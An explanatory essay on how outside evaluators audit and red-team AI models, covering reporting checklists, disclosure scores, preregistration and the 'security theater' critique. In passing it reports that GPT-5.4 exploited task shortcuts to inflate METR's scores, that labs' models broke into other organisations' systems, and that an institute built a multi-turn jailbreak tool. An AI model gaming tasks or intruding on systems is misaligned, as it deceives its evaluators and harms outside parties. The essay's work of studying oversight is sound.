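Developers and evaluators that work together have since adopted parts of this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix the problems they find before publication. OpenAI's agreements with the embedded assessors also include disclosure periods, and Transluce has its own policy on how much warning to give. A student with no such agreement still needs legal protection and somewhere to send the report.

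### What a report should contain

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, reviewed 25 earlier papers and interviewed ten experts to work out what readers need in order to weigh an evaluation. Their checklist covers six subjects:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they tested and why, and which changes would make the result out of date
- how they tested it and how to interpret the scores
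- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how the company chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

The evaluators should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations. They can satisfy the checklist by disclosing a weakness. For example, if nobody reviewed the report, they can still get full marks for reporting on review by saying so and explaining why.

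OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) covers the testing itself in more detail. It asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating what a model can do, comparing models or testing safeguards, because each claim needs a different setup. For example, a test of whether safeguards hold up against experts should use the strongest credible attack within a stated budget, including any software a real attacker might build. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, it built a program that kept a jailbreak working over many turns. Testers who tried only simple prompts could have missed how serious the attack was.

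A larger computing budget can change the result. In another of the institute's tests, performance on simulated cyberattacks improved by up to 59% when the model could use ten times as much text, and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI advises evaluators to describe such a score as performance at that budget rather than the most the model can do.

It also recommends that they report how they checked for misleading scores. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People then reviewed the model's successes and found that it had sometimes exploited shortcuts in the tasks. Without the successes that relied on shortcuts, the estimate fell to about six hours.

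OpenAI's list omits who paid the evaluators, who chose them and who could veto publication. A report could follow all the list's advice and still leave out what a suspicious reader most wants to know, so readers need these three details as well as the items on the list.

Even a complete report can mislead if the evaluators chose their criterion after seeing the results, or if the company published only the best of several reports. Suppose a red team has a 10% chance of missing a certain flaw. If the company commissions five independent campaigns, there is a 41% chance that at least one will miss the flaw, and the company could publish only that campaign's report.

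The advance registration that Brundage and colleagues suggest would make both tricks easier to spot. Before testing, the auditor would deposit a dated plan with someone the company doesn't control. An adaptive red team can't register its prompts, but the auditor can register the version under test, the success criterion, the number of campaigns, the time limit and the people who will judge the outputs. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for red teams could serve as a template, because it also includes a question, to be answered in advance, about how much risk is acceptable. The auditor could still change the plan if something unexpected turned up, as long as they explained the change in the report. To keep attackers from learning the plan, whoever holds it could publish it only after the company had fixed the flaws.

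### How often reports meet these requirements

Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between October 2023 and February 2025. Each report got 0 for leaving a subject out, 1 for covering it minimally and 2 for covering it thoroughly. The average score across all subjects was 0.86.

| Subject | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
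| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection, payment and conflicts | 0.15 |

Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about access and resources, and none covered them thoroughly. Three mentioned how the company selected or paid people or handled conflicts of interest, but they mostly discussed the people hired for comparison with the model rather than the evaluators. None stated what would make the results out of date.

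The sample includes both outside evaluations and developers' papers about their own models, so the averages don't describe independent audits alone. The scores also measure how much a report disclosed, not how good its tests were. But the lowest scores are for information that would have been easy to provide, since evaluators know how long they worked and who paid them.

Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws and company policies, and found that only two required or recommended that reports describe the evaluators' access and resources.

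### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed six red-teaming exercises, mostly by AI companies, and 104 research papers. In all six exercises, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But the researchers argue that companies and policymakers who present red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk come close to *security theater*, meaning visible precautions that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them.

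They point out that people use the term for such different activities that the public learns very little from hearing that a company "red-teamed" its model. Each exercise covers only some risks, and paid volunteers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tend to attack whatever is easiest to break. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and none published the full cost. It was often unclear whether anyone had fixed the problems, and none of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model. A company can therefore use red-teaming as a stamp of approval without revealing what it found or fixed.

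Feffer and colleagues also complain that researchers concentrate on the wrong risks. They classified 69 of the papers as dealing only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 as dealing only with harms they say are unacceptable in any context, such as writing phishing emails. This part is less convincing, because a company might reasonably want a phishing email to train its staff, and people can disagree about what hate speech is while agreeing that it does harm.

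Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, published *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler et al., 2023), which calls for concrete definitions of harm and for other evaluations alongside red-teaming.

The evidence has two important limits: all six cases are from 2023 or earlier, and companies may do more than they disclose, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. That would make the public claims poorly supported rather than false. Outsiders still depended on companies' disclosures in 2026. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz credits the labs with disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, but says nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

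Developers reply that outside testing improves their products. OpenAI says it uses outsiders to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots, and that these outsiders both run their own evaluations and review its methods. It adds in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that testing by the American and British governments' AI institutes led to concrete improvements. The British institute's work on GPT-5.6 supports this claim, although the fixes it prompted didn't show that the model was secure.

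Evaluators tend to accept more of the criticism. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports continuing doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence.

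Current practice has addressed the criticism of vagueness best, at least where evaluators follow the newer guidance. Apollo, for instance, is testing four stated claims about OpenAI's models, including that training didn't reward the models for undermining their developers. Readers can later check whether the evidence supports each claim. Follow-up has also improved where evaluators and developers describe the fixes. Guidance on reporting is better than it was, but Staufer and colleagues' count ended before OpenAI published its playbook, so it can't show whether evaluators follow the playbook.

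The weakest reply concerns how release decisions are made. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. If a company has not decided which result would stop a release, it can release a model despite a red team's report of a serious failure and break none of its own rules. A company could answer this part of the charge by registering that result before testing starts and naming the person who must act on it.
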